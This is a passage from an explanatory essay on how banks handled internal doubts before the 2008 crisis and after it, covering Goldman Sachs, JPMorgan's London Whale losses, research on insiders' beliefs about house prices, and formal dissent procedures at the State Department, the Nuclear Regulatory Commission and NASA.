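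The more serious criticism concerns how Goldman treated the buyers of its CDOs. The subcommittee found that Goldman recommended four CDOs, Hudson, Anderson, Timberwolf and Abacus, without fully disclosing what it knew or what it stood to gain. It told Hudson investors that its interests were "aligned" with theirs while it held the entire short side of the deal. It also told them that Hudson's assets came from the wider market, although it had chosen and priced them itself. In 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle a Securities and Exchange Commission case over Abacus.

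Goldman Sachs replied that it had never created mortgage products designed to fail, and that the housing collapse had caused the losses. It said its CDO buyers were mainly large institutions that had detailed information and could do their own research. The buyers may therefore deserve some of the blame, but that does not excuse Goldman for telling them it was on their side.

The doubts inside Goldman protected its shareholders much more than its clients. Some of the risk moved to buyers who had heard a more optimistic account. A regulator looking only at Goldman's books would have seen an improvement, but the financial system as a whole held the same bad mortgages.

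Deutsche Bank's top CDO trader had a role like Sparks's and openly despised the product, but did not persuade the rest of the bank to get rid of enough of it. The trader called assets going into one of the bank's CDOs "crap" and "pigs", and the bank hurried to sell the deal. The bank still lost $4.5 billion when the mortgage market collapsed.

### JPMorgan and the missing data on house prices

J.P. Morgan had invented the deal that gave super seniors their name, but it kept few super seniors made from subprime mortgages. The journalist Gillian Tett explains why in *Fool's Gold* (2009), which draws on interviews with the bankers involved. In the late 1990s, clients asked the team behind Bistro to build similar deals from mortgages. The team had records of company defaults that covered several recessions, but no modern record of a national fall in American house prices, so it could not tell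 how many borrowers would default together if one happened. The team did a few mortgage deals and then largely left the business to others.

Standard & Poor's lacked the same data and assumed a correlation of 0.3. A rating agency has to enter some figure to rate a security, but a bank can turn down the deal. The bankers were also used to thinking about correlation, because they had built the corporate version of the product. They only had to notice that no data supported their estimate, which did not require predicting a housing crash.

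By 2005 JPMorgan was under pressure to catch up with rivals that were making large profits from mortgage CDOs. According to Tett, Bill Winters, who helped run its investment bank, could not see how the business made enough money once the bank paid to get rid of the super senior risk. For example, a $600 million super senior tranche that pays 0.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate earns $1.5 million a year. If insuring it costs 0.2 points, $300,000 is left to cover capital, staff and the chance that the insurer fails. Rivals earned more mainly because they kept the risk and treated it as close to zero, as UBS did.

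Another part of JPMorgan collected payments on home loans and could see borrowers falling behind, which strengthened these doubts. Shawn Tully's 2008 Fortune article *Jamie Dimon's SWAT Team* reported that in October 2006 chief executive Jamie Dimon telephoned the head of securitised products and told him to cut the bank's subprime holdings. The Senior Supervisors Group described the same use of consumer-lending data at some of the better firms it reviewed.

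JPMorgan still wrote down about $1.3 billion on subprime positions in the last quarter of 2007, compared with about $18 billion at Citigroup. The accounts of JPMorgan's reasoning date from after the crisis, when its bankers had reason to remember themselves as cautious. But its small holdings are documented, and the argument about profit does not depend on hindsight, because anyone could have done the calculation in 2005.

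### How much credit the survivors deserve

The supervisors interviewed managers in November 2007, when everyone knew which firms had lost money. A manager at a successful firm would naturally describe its meetings as open and rigorous, and an interviewer would be inclined to believe it. If house prices had recovered in 2007, Goldman's three-hour meeting could have been remembered as one where nervous executives decided to sell too early.

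Chance alone would also have produced some winners. If each of eleven firms had tossed a coin in 2006 to decide whether to cut its mortgage holdings, five or six would have cut them and later looked wise. Those firms would have shared some practices, and anyone studying them afterwards could have mistaken those practices for the reason the firms did well. The Senior Supervisors Group wrote only that the firms' practices "may be associated" with performance, and it stressed that it had finished its analysis before the turmoil ended.

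How the firms compare depends heavily on the date chosen. Lehman Brothers reported a record profit for 2007 and would have ranked among the stronger firms on that year's results, but it went bankrupt nine months later.

Government support also helped Goldman survive. After the government bailed out AIG, the insurer paid its trading partners, including $12.9 billion to Goldman. Goldman has said it had enough collateral and other protection to withstand AIG's failure, but it never had to rely on that protection in a general collapse.

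A fair test would also include firms that had the right doubts and failed anyway. Executives at Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, wrote that the housing market "signifies a bubble", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its chief credit officer complained that aggressive sales staff had continually blocked attempts to enforce stricter lending. The bank went on making risky loans until it failed in 2008.

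Even so, some of the practices are more convincing than others because there is a clear reason they should work. A firm that values its own holdings can notice a loss before the rating agencies do, regardless of how its managers describe their meetings. Praise for "dialogue" is harder to assess because the word can mean almost anything. JPMorgan had another chance to act on a warning a few years later, which makes it a better test than another interview would be.

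### The same bank in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. It also ran a collection of credit derivatives, the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which was supposed to protect the bank in a downturn. One of its traders in London, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

The Senate subcommittee that had investigated Goldman also examined JPMorgan's trades, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The report's figures come from the bank's records and recorded telephone calls. At the end of 2011, senior managers wanted the portfolio to use less capital. Closing positions would have been expensive, so the traders added new ones meant to offset the old ones. In the first three months of 2012, the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

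Unlike the super seniors at UBS, these positions set off alarms. The Chief Investment Office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April:

| Measure | What it showed | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, old model | $132m in late January, enough to push the whole bank over its limit | Raised the bank-wide limit temporarily, then changed the model |
| VaR, new model | $66m | Accepted the figure |
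| Loss from a small rise in credit spreads | More than 1,000% over its limit by mid-April | Let the breach continue while staff argued for a different limit |
| Comprehensive Risk Measure | A possible loss of $6.3bn in a year, calculated in February | Dismissed the result |

Credit spreads are the extra interest that investors demand for lending to riskier borrowers. The Comprehensive Risk Measure was a newer calculation that the bank needed to meet capital rules. It covered a year instead of one day and estimated much more extreme losses than VaR did.

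Work on the new VaR model had begun the year before, and its developer thought the old model overstated the risk, so the new one was not simply a trick to escape the limit. But staff pressed for quick approval while the bank was over its limit, and the reviewers approved the model even though it relied on someone copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. The bank's own investigation, published in January 2013, found an error in one formula. The spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, the correct answer is 9.5% (0.2 ÷ 2.1), but the spreadsheet gave 4.8% (0.2 ÷ 4.2). This made the rates look half as volatile as they were.

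The VaR figure halved overnight although the holdings had hardly changed, which should have made managers suspicious. They accepted it, and the old model's warning disappeared. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected its reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The bank was much more sceptical of the measure that produced bad news. After seeing the $6.3 billion estimate, Peter Weiland, the senior market-risk officer in the Chief Investment Office, wrote that the new numbers looked "like garbage". He had some reason to doubt them, because the measure was new and its results were two to three times higher than earlier ones. But the portfolio had also been growing quickly. The eventual loss of about $6.2 billion was close to the estimate, partly by coincidence, because the measure described an extreme outcome and was not a forecast.

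Here a risk officer disregarded a model's warning, and another model made the warning easier to disregard by showing that the risk had fallen. JPMorgan had several measures with different assumptions, as the supervisors had recommended in 2008, but its staff questioned the assumptions behind the alarming results much harder than those behind the reassuring ones.

Iksil had doubts too. In January the traders began to value their positions at favourable prices instead of at the midpoint of the range dealers quoted, which kept some of the losses out of the daily reports. In a recorded call in mid-March, Iksil told a colleague that the growing gap between their values and the midpoint was getting "idiotic". He had also told his superiors that the portfolio was in trouble, but they kept looking for a way to defend the positions. The bank later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million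 to correct the valuations.

This deprived JPMorgan of a reliable daily profit and loss figure, the signal that had prompted Goldman's meeting in 2006. There were still other signals. Trading partners disputed the values, and by April the disputes over collateral had reached $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank, which held some of the same kinds of derivatives, was valuing them at the middle of the range. For several months, JPMorgan let the traders who were losing money use more favorable prices than its investment bank used for the same contracts.

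## Evidence across many banks: silenced doubt or shared belief

The firms described so far left unusually full records, mostly because they failed, lost large sums or were investigated. Their cases cannot show how common silenced warnings were across the industry. Larger samples give a better idea, and researchers have studied hundreds of bank employees, banks' published forecasts and the risk departments of dozens of banks.

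### What each explanation predicts

One explanation of the crisis is that people inside the banks saw the danger, but their bosses silenced or overruled them. Some risk managers have given this account. Madelyn Antoncic wrote that everyone at Lehman Brothers saw the train wreck coming, and Aaron Brown said that risk measures were rising while firms took on more risk. The official US inquiry wrote, "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions." *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested that claim.

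The other explanation is that most insiders, like most other people, believed American house prices would not fall far. If so, few of them had doubts that their banks could have silenced.

| | Insiders saw the danger | Most insiders shared the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Their own homes | They sell, or at least stop buying, before the peak | They buy as much as other people, or more |
| Their forecasts | A large fall in house prices looks likely | A large fall looks very unlikely |
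| Risk officers | Banks that give them power lose less | Their power makes little difference |

The last row is the least reliable, because a powerful risk officer may limit a bank's losses without having foreseen anything.

### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

People who expect house prices to collapse have good reason not to buy a second home, and their bosses have no say in the decision. Cheng and colleagues therefore used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. These were vice presidents, managing directors and others below the top executives, at firms that issued mortgage securities or invested in them. The researchers deliberately included many people from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Citigroup, AIG and Lehman.

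For comparison, the economists traced 400 analysts who followed large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked for similar firms and also had good years during the boom. A further 400 people were lawyers outside real estate, of similar age and working in the same places as the securitisation staff. The figures below are per 100 homeowners:

| | Securitisation staff | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
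|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra home or a dearer one, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought an extra home or a dearer one, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The securitisation staff were still buying homes in 2005. After allowing for age and for people who already owned several homes, they made about seven more purchases per 100 homeowners that year than the equity analysts did. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller gap with the lawyers could be. Between 2000 and 2010, the securitisation staff would have done better to keep the homes they started with, and their trading cost them about 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trading did.

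The 161 people in the sample who worked for issuers of mortgage securities did about six points worse on their own homes than the 239 who worked for investors. This is evidence against the common belief that the bankers who sold these securities knew they were rubbish.

Bonuses may also explain this buying. The securitisation staff's average income, as stated on mortgage applications, rose by 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts, and people who get a big raise tend to buy bigger houses. However, anyone who foresaw a housing crash should have expected the bonuses to stop, and there is no sign that these buyers were cautious. They paid an average of 3.4 times their income for a home during the boom, up from 3.2 before it.

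The study is good evidence against widespread foresight, but it could easily miss a worried minority. Suppose one in ten of the securitisation staff had expected a crash and bought nothing in 2005. The average would be the same if the rest had bought at a rate of 13.4 per 100 instead of 12.1. Dissenters are usually a minority, so an average is a poor way to look for them. The study also sampled people who issued and bought the securities, and did not focus on the risk officers whose warnings matter most here.

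Home purchases also do not show what people thought of subprime loans. A trader could think the loans in a CDO were bad and still expect house prices to rise in a wealthy suburb. Some people may also have protected themselves in ways that property records do not show, such as betting against homebuilders' shares.

Silence may also have helped create the shared belief. If the few pessimists at a bank kept quiet, their colleagues would have had less reason to doubt the market and gone on buying houses in good faith. Cheng and colleagues mention groupthink and wishful thinking as possible causes of the optimism, but their tests cannot separate one cause from another.

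The comparison groups weaken the case against the risk models. Lawyers do not use Value-at-Risk or the Gaussian copula at work, yet they also kept buying additional homes and more expensive ones in 2005 and 2006. Whatever made people confident about house prices also influenced many who had never seen a bank's risk report. In a preliminary April 2012 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than securitisation managers did with theirs. People who knew property well but worked outside the banks may have judged the market more soberly.

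### Forecasts with the right losses and the wrong odds

Banks did calculate what a fall in house prices would do. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reproduce a forecast that Lehman analysts published in August 2005 for a pool of new subprime loans:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
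| (unnamed) | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The loss estimates were good. In the meltdown scenario, house prices fall by about 14% in total. Actual prices fell by more than 30% across 20 large American cities, and by 2012 the expected loss on similar loans was about 22%.

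The problem was the probabilities the analysts assigned to the scenarios, which gave an average loss of 6.0%. If they had given the meltdown a 50% chance and scaled down the other scenarios to match, the average would have been 11.3%. They could have done this by changing only their opinion about house prices and keeping their model of how borrowers behave.

Analysts at JPMorgan were similarly hopeful after prices began to fall. In December 2006 they saw "early stabilization signs", and in September 2007 they thought prices were "near bottom", but the title of their report that November began with "UGLY!"

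Foote and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, conclude that investors understood the risks but were too optimistic about house prices. However, the forecasts they cite were published by banks that sold mortgage securities. An analyst who privately put the chance of a meltdown at 30% would have had a good reason to publish 5%, so silenced doubt would be especially hard to detect in these forecasts. The home purchases are more convincing evidence that the optimism was sincere, because people don't buy second homes to please their employers' clients.

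Foote and colleagues also point out that insiders lost the most. By June 2008, Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch had together lost about $118 billion on mortgages. A firm's losses are weak evidence of what its employees believed, because the employees may have already collected their bonuses. Employees' personal investments are stronger evidence. Executives at Bear Stearns, an investment bank involved in every stage of subprime lending, had their own money in two of its hedge funds that suffered enormous losses in 2007.

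The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages before he made $15 billion betting against them. His team had noticed that house prices rose 1.4% a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000, and then more than 7% a year until 2005. Prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to the old trend. Anyone could have done this calculation, so Paulson did not need inside information from a bank. His timing also mattered, because a fund that made the same bet in 2003 would have had to keep paying for it for years before prices turned.

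### The warning in Lehman's own table

A shared belief in rising house prices does not fully explain why banks held so many super senior CDO tranches. The Lehman analysts thought a meltdown unlikely, but they gave it a 5% probability, which is high for a disaster that is supposed to be nearly impossible.

Cordell and colleagues' figures imply that losses of about 8% on subprime pools would wipe out the BBB tranches and any CDO made of them. The analysts gave a combined probability of 20% to their pessimistic and meltdown scenarios, both of which exceed that level. Their figures imply that the AAA-rated top layer of such a CDO had perhaps a 5% to 20% chance of heavy losses. By contrast, Standard & Poor's CDO model assumed that a AAA security had a 0.008% chance of defaulting within three years.

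A bank could have seen that something was wrong, without predicting the crash, by applying its mortgage analysts' numbers to its CDOs. Foote and colleagues explain that the banks, like the rating agencies, had different people analyze mortgages and CDOs, and that the CDO analysts relied on the historical record, in which BBB tranches had never failed in large numbers at the same time.

In the subtitle of a 2005 presentation on subprime securities, UBS said that it was almost all about home prices. The bank's mortgage analysts also published estimates in which even a small fall in prices would wipe out the BBB tranches. Foote and colleagues ask why these analysts did not tell their coworkers what this meant for the CDOs. They suggest that people who saw the danger "may not have been listened to", or may have had no incentive to speak up. They offer no evidence for either explanation, and the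 mortgage analysts may never have thought about the CDOs. UBS's researchers, at least, did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (November 2007) observed that chief risk officers were gaining influence just as risk management seemed to have failed across the industry. If these officers had doubts but lacked the power to act on them, banks that gave them more power should have done better.

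Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index for each bank and year from six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
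- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli combined these into a single score using a statistical method called principal component analysis. They measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

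Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher had about 11% less tail risk. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference was associated with 5% less tail risk in comparisons between banks and 13% less in comparisons of the same bank across years. A 13% reduction would turn a typical bad-day fall of 4.7% into one of about 4.1%. An improvement of that size would not have rescued a bank with $50 billion of super seniors.

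The evidence on mortgage holdings is weaker. Banks with higher scores seemed to own fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the difference mostly disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the biggest banks' especially large holdings. If strong risk officers had seen the mortgage danger and stopped their banks from buying, the effect should have shown up in these holdings.

Cause and effect are also hard to establish. A cautious bank may both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky business, so the officer may get credit for the effects of the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores afterwards, and they did not strengthen their risk departments more than other banks did. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole effect,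 but the economists concede that the effects of risk appetite and risk management are very difficult to separate.

René Stulz argues that good risk management need not mean less risk, which further complicates the test. The data partly support him, since banks with higher scores tended to have less capital and larger derivatives trading businesses.

### More risk officers and more derivatives

The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a much less favorable conclusion about risk officers in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, which followed 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks held more of the new and untested derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers.

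Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two reasons. One is that the new officers wanted to earn the highest return for each unit of measured risk, and did not see their job as keeping risk low. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says risk officers "rebranded themselves" and cut the safety margins that banks had kept below their limits, because they thought these margins did nothing for shareholders.

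Suppose one desk earns $40 million a year on ordinary loans with a measured risk of $200 million, a return of 20%. Another earns $25 million on super seniors with a measured risk of $20 million, a return of 125%. A risk officer who trusts these figures will recommend more super seniors. If the true risk of the super seniors is $5 billion, their return is only 0.5%, but an officer who relies on the bank's model cannot know that.

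The other proposed reason is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to misbehave afterwards. Once a bank had a chief risk officer, other managers may have felt that someone else was managing risk and watched their own risks less closely.

Here too, it is unclear whether appointing a chief risk officer caused the growth in derivatives. A bank that plans to expand in derivatives has good reason to hire one first, so the plan could explain both the appointment and the growth. Regulators were also pressing banks to control their risks, probably hardest where business was becoming more complicated.

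The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin examine what happened after a bank appointed a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also includes the officer's rank and pay and the board's attention to risk. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, 40% of banks had a chief risk officer or an equivalent in 1994. By 2008 all of them did, so the title no longer distinguished one bank from another, but even in 2009 fewer than half had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. The studies also measure different outcomes, derivatives holdings in the first and losses on a bank's worst days in the second. Derivatives can reduce a bank's risk as well as increase it, so a bank could hold more of them and still have smaller losses on those days.

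Plausibly, appointing a risk officer with little power reassures people without restraining risk-taking, while a powerful one restrains it somewhat. Neither study tests this directly. Formal rank is also an imperfect measure of power, since Lehman executives overruled an experienced chief risk officer before replacing her.

Legal requirements can help separate cause from effect, because a bank that appoints a risk officer under compulsion was not necessarily cautious already. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used the law as a natural experiment and found that neither requirement had a causal effect on risk. This makes it more likely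 that much of Ellul and Yerramilli's result reflects banks that were already cautious. But a bank may give little authority to a risk officer it appoints only because the law requires one, and most of the largest banks already had a chief risk officer, so the law probably changed less for them.

### How far the firm cases can be generalised

None of these studies counts warnings. The firm cases are good evidence that some banks silenced people, but poor evidence of how often this happened. To find that out, a researcher would need internal records from both banks that did well and banks that did badly.

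These cases also concern different subjects from the broader studies. Joseph St. Denis worried about valuations at AIG, Paul Moore about sales pressure at HBOS and Richard Bowen about defective loan files at Citigroup. None of these concerns depended on a view about national house prices. Managers could have punished all three men while sincerely believing, along with most of their staff, that house prices would hold up.

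The evidence on house prices favours shared belief over silenced doubt, and UBS probably resembles the typical large bank more than Lehman does. We have no comparable evidence that everyone agreed on narrower questions, such as loan quality or the size of a position, and the people who checked these often knew more than those who made the decisions.

Shared optimism also makes a warning easier to dismiss. An executive who expects house prices to rise can accept the 17.1% loss in the meltdown row of Lehman's table and point to the 5% probability beside it, without threatening or excluding the person who warned of a crash.

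## Rules and procedures meant to protect disagreement, and how well they work

A ban on retaliation is not enough to get a warning a fair hearing, because executives can dismiss the warning without punishing anyone. Some organisations have tried more. Bank regulators told banks to have independent people criticise their models. The US nuclear regulator and the State Department set up formal channels for dissent, and NASA gave some engineers authority that its project managers don't have. Many others simply ask someone to argue the opposite case.

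### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the text in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) makes "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed.

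Effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers need a reason to find faults, and they are more likely to have one if they did not build the model and their pay doesn't depend on it. They must also know enough to find them, and have the authority or standing to get them fixed. Before the crisis, the modellers who disliked the Gaussian copula were competent, but their banks' bonuses depended on it. HBOS appointed risk directors who had never worked in risk. Lehman's chief risk officer had the knowledge and the motive but was losing influence.

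Banks are supposed to review their models routinely, whether or not anyone complains. A review can therefore find a flaw that nobody was worried about, which a complaints procedure can't do.

Banks rarely publish what their reviewers find, so outsiders cannot count the models that the regulators' guidance on model review has improved. In one well-documented failure, JPMorgan's reviewers hurriedly approved a new VaR model in January 2012, nine months after the guidance was issued. The model halved the measured risk of the bank's credit derivatives. The regulators had warned that people who use a model rarely challenge a result that benefits them, and may think the model is safe because its results look good. They therefore wanted criticism from outside the business, but JPMorgan's reviewers gave way to the same pressure even though they worked outside it.

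The guidance would also have done little about a model that every bank shared. Under the FDIC text, published research and "sound industry practice" should support a model's design, and the Gaussian copula had plenty of both. A reviewer would therefore have found it harder to argue for replacing the model than for keeping it. The guidance also says that banks should consider whether several of their own models rely on the same data or assumptions, but it doesn't make any bank's reviewers responsible for noticing that other banks have made the same mistake.

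SR 11-7 is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the other two regulators adopted the same revision. Effective challenge survives, and reviewers still need expertise, independence and standing. Several other things changed:

- The guidance is now mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- The regulators say that the quality of a review depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 text put more weight on separating reviewers from developers.
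- The warning about users who challenge only unwelcome results is gone.
- Simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets no longer counts as a model. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it used statistics, although its spreadsheet error was simple arithmetic.

The agencies also stated that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. This gives reviewers less leverage over stubborn managers. The change may also help, because a bank that no longer has to document every minor model can spend more time on the dangerous ones.

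The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing that use, which, according to Newsroom America, sets no new expectations for banks.

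### The State Department's Dissent Channel

A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 described employees who had noticed problems before the crisis but were afraid to contradict their superiors. It recommended a formal channel for such concerns. Progress was slow, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. In 2013 only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things constructively, and in 2017 the Fed was still developing independent channels at its regional banks.

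The State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, when its leaders were worried about leaks and about how little they had heard from staff who disagreed with the Vietnam War. Any American who works directly for the department can use it to send a message past their bosses to the policy planning staff in the secretary of state's office. The planning staff usually reply within 60 days, but they don't have to investigate the dissent or answer its arguments.

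Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, diplomats have used the State Department's Dissent Channel only five to ten times a year. It has occasionally worked. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan was confusingly divided, and the department's leaders reconsidered how they handled the region. More often, the department replied by restating its existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the US embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, heard informally much later that his memo had merit, but "not enough to stop 'the train moving down the tracks.'"

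Department policy forbids retaliation, but the penalties have been light. In 1978 a board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia who had used the channel. It removed several poor ratings from Purcell's file but did nothing to the ambassador. In the 1990s the ambassador to Ireland kept her job after the secretary of state formally reprimanded her for retaliating against two subordinates.

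In early 2017 more than 1,000 employees signed a single message against President Trump's ban on travellers from certain Muslim-majority countries. After it leaked, the White House press secretary said the signers should "either get with the program or they can go". The number of signatures suggests that people feel safer dissenting as a group, which a single risk officer at a bank usually cannot do.

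POGO also heard a more favourable explanation for the low numbers, that employees may be comfortable disagreeing in less formal ways. The count can't show whether this is right, because a department could produce five messages a year whether its employees were comfortable disagreeing or afraid to.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demands more of its managers. In 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant, it introduced the differing professional opinion (DPO). An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established NRC position can file one, and the NRC then forms a panel, usually of at least three people. Where possible, the panellists come from outside the chains of command involved, and one should come from a list the dissenter provides. The panel reads documents, interviews staff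 and writes a report. A senior manager then decides, and an employee who is still unhappy can appeal to the agency's top career official.

Since 2006, staff who disagree with a draft they are working on have also had a quicker procedure, called non-concurrence. From 2010 to 2018, staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three DPOs a year.

Some dissents led to changes. In 2019 an employee disputed the NRC's position on reactor fuel and lost, but after an appeal the agency clarified or changed several of its policies and processes. Dissent can also correct too much caution. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a staff member who argued that the NRC had sanctioned the Cooper plant in Nebraska over things that broke no rules, and the review panel agreed.

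Dissenters' opinions of the process differ widely between surveys. NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 people who had filed DPOs and still worked at the agency. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. But Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of staff who had filed formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them, and only 32% thought anyone had fully considered their views. In a 2016 survey of DPO filers, everyone who replied reported some harm, such as exclusion from meetings.

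The favourable survey left out anyone who had quit, and those people may have had the worst experiences. The others have their own weakness, since people who lose an argument may blame it for their next bad review. The best check comes from the NRC's inspector general, who looked at actual ratings in 2010. In several cases the dissenter's rating fell in the period right after the filing, but the inspector general could not show that the filing caused the drop.

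The NRC's internal study of reprisals, which it released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), covers the rest of the staff:

| Share of staff who thought that | Early survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| it was safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| people could tell their superiors the truth without reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |

All of this improvement came before 2010. In 2015 about 62% of employees were willing to use one of the two procedures and about 15% were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82% gave fear of the consequences as the reason. They made up about one in eight of all employees, a small share for a large agency, but one that could easily include the only person who has noticed a problem.

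DPOs have also been slow, with most cases between 2005 and 2013 taking 200 to 300 days. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence let the reactor run for 10 days with only one generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed formal objections. A DPO that took 200 days would have been decided only after the 62-day extension had ended.

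Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO) from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15, and two trial cases averaged 7.5. Staff who handle a case will work on nothing else until they finish, which seems a clear improvement. The NRC will also rank each dissent by its importance to safety and spend less effort on the minor ones.

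Ranking concerns by importance saves time but is risky, because someone has to judge how important a concern is before anyone has investigated it. If the dissenter doubts something everyone else believes, the person ranking the concern probably believes it too. In 2005 almost any bank would have ranked a doubt about AAA securities near the bottom.

The NRC's reviewer, John Harrison, had recommended more flexible handling of minor cases eight years earlier. His report, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and found wide agreement that they should not be judged by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Those he interviewed also largely agreed that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a decent reason to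 keep them, but procedures kept for that reason could survive without ever preventing an accident.

Written records of dissent can help people outside the agency. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested non-concurrences filed within the agency. If HBOS had kept similar files, its later investigators would have needed to rely less on people's memories of who had objected to what.

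### Technical authority at NASA

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. A computer model called Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result, partly because Crater usually overstated damage and nobody had tested it on such a large piece. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, and all seven astronauts died.

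The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that the people responsible for the schedule and budget also decided which safety requirements they could waive. It recommended giving the requirements, and any exceptions to them, to a separate technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created one and later split it into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. A project manager who wants an exception has to get it from someone who does not work for the project. If they disagree, more senior officials decide, up to NASA's administrator if necessary.

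NASA also introduced a procedure for anyone who thinks a decision is against the agency's interests. According to POGO, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's argument, or make their case in person if time is short. The decision usually waits, but a manager can go ahead if they acknowledge the risk and accept responsibility for it. At least two disputes have reached the head of the agency. One NASA official helped with two disputes that took between four and seven months.

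The technical authority was publicly tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they feared that foam would break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue at the International Space Station. The two men recorded their objections and accepted the decision. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

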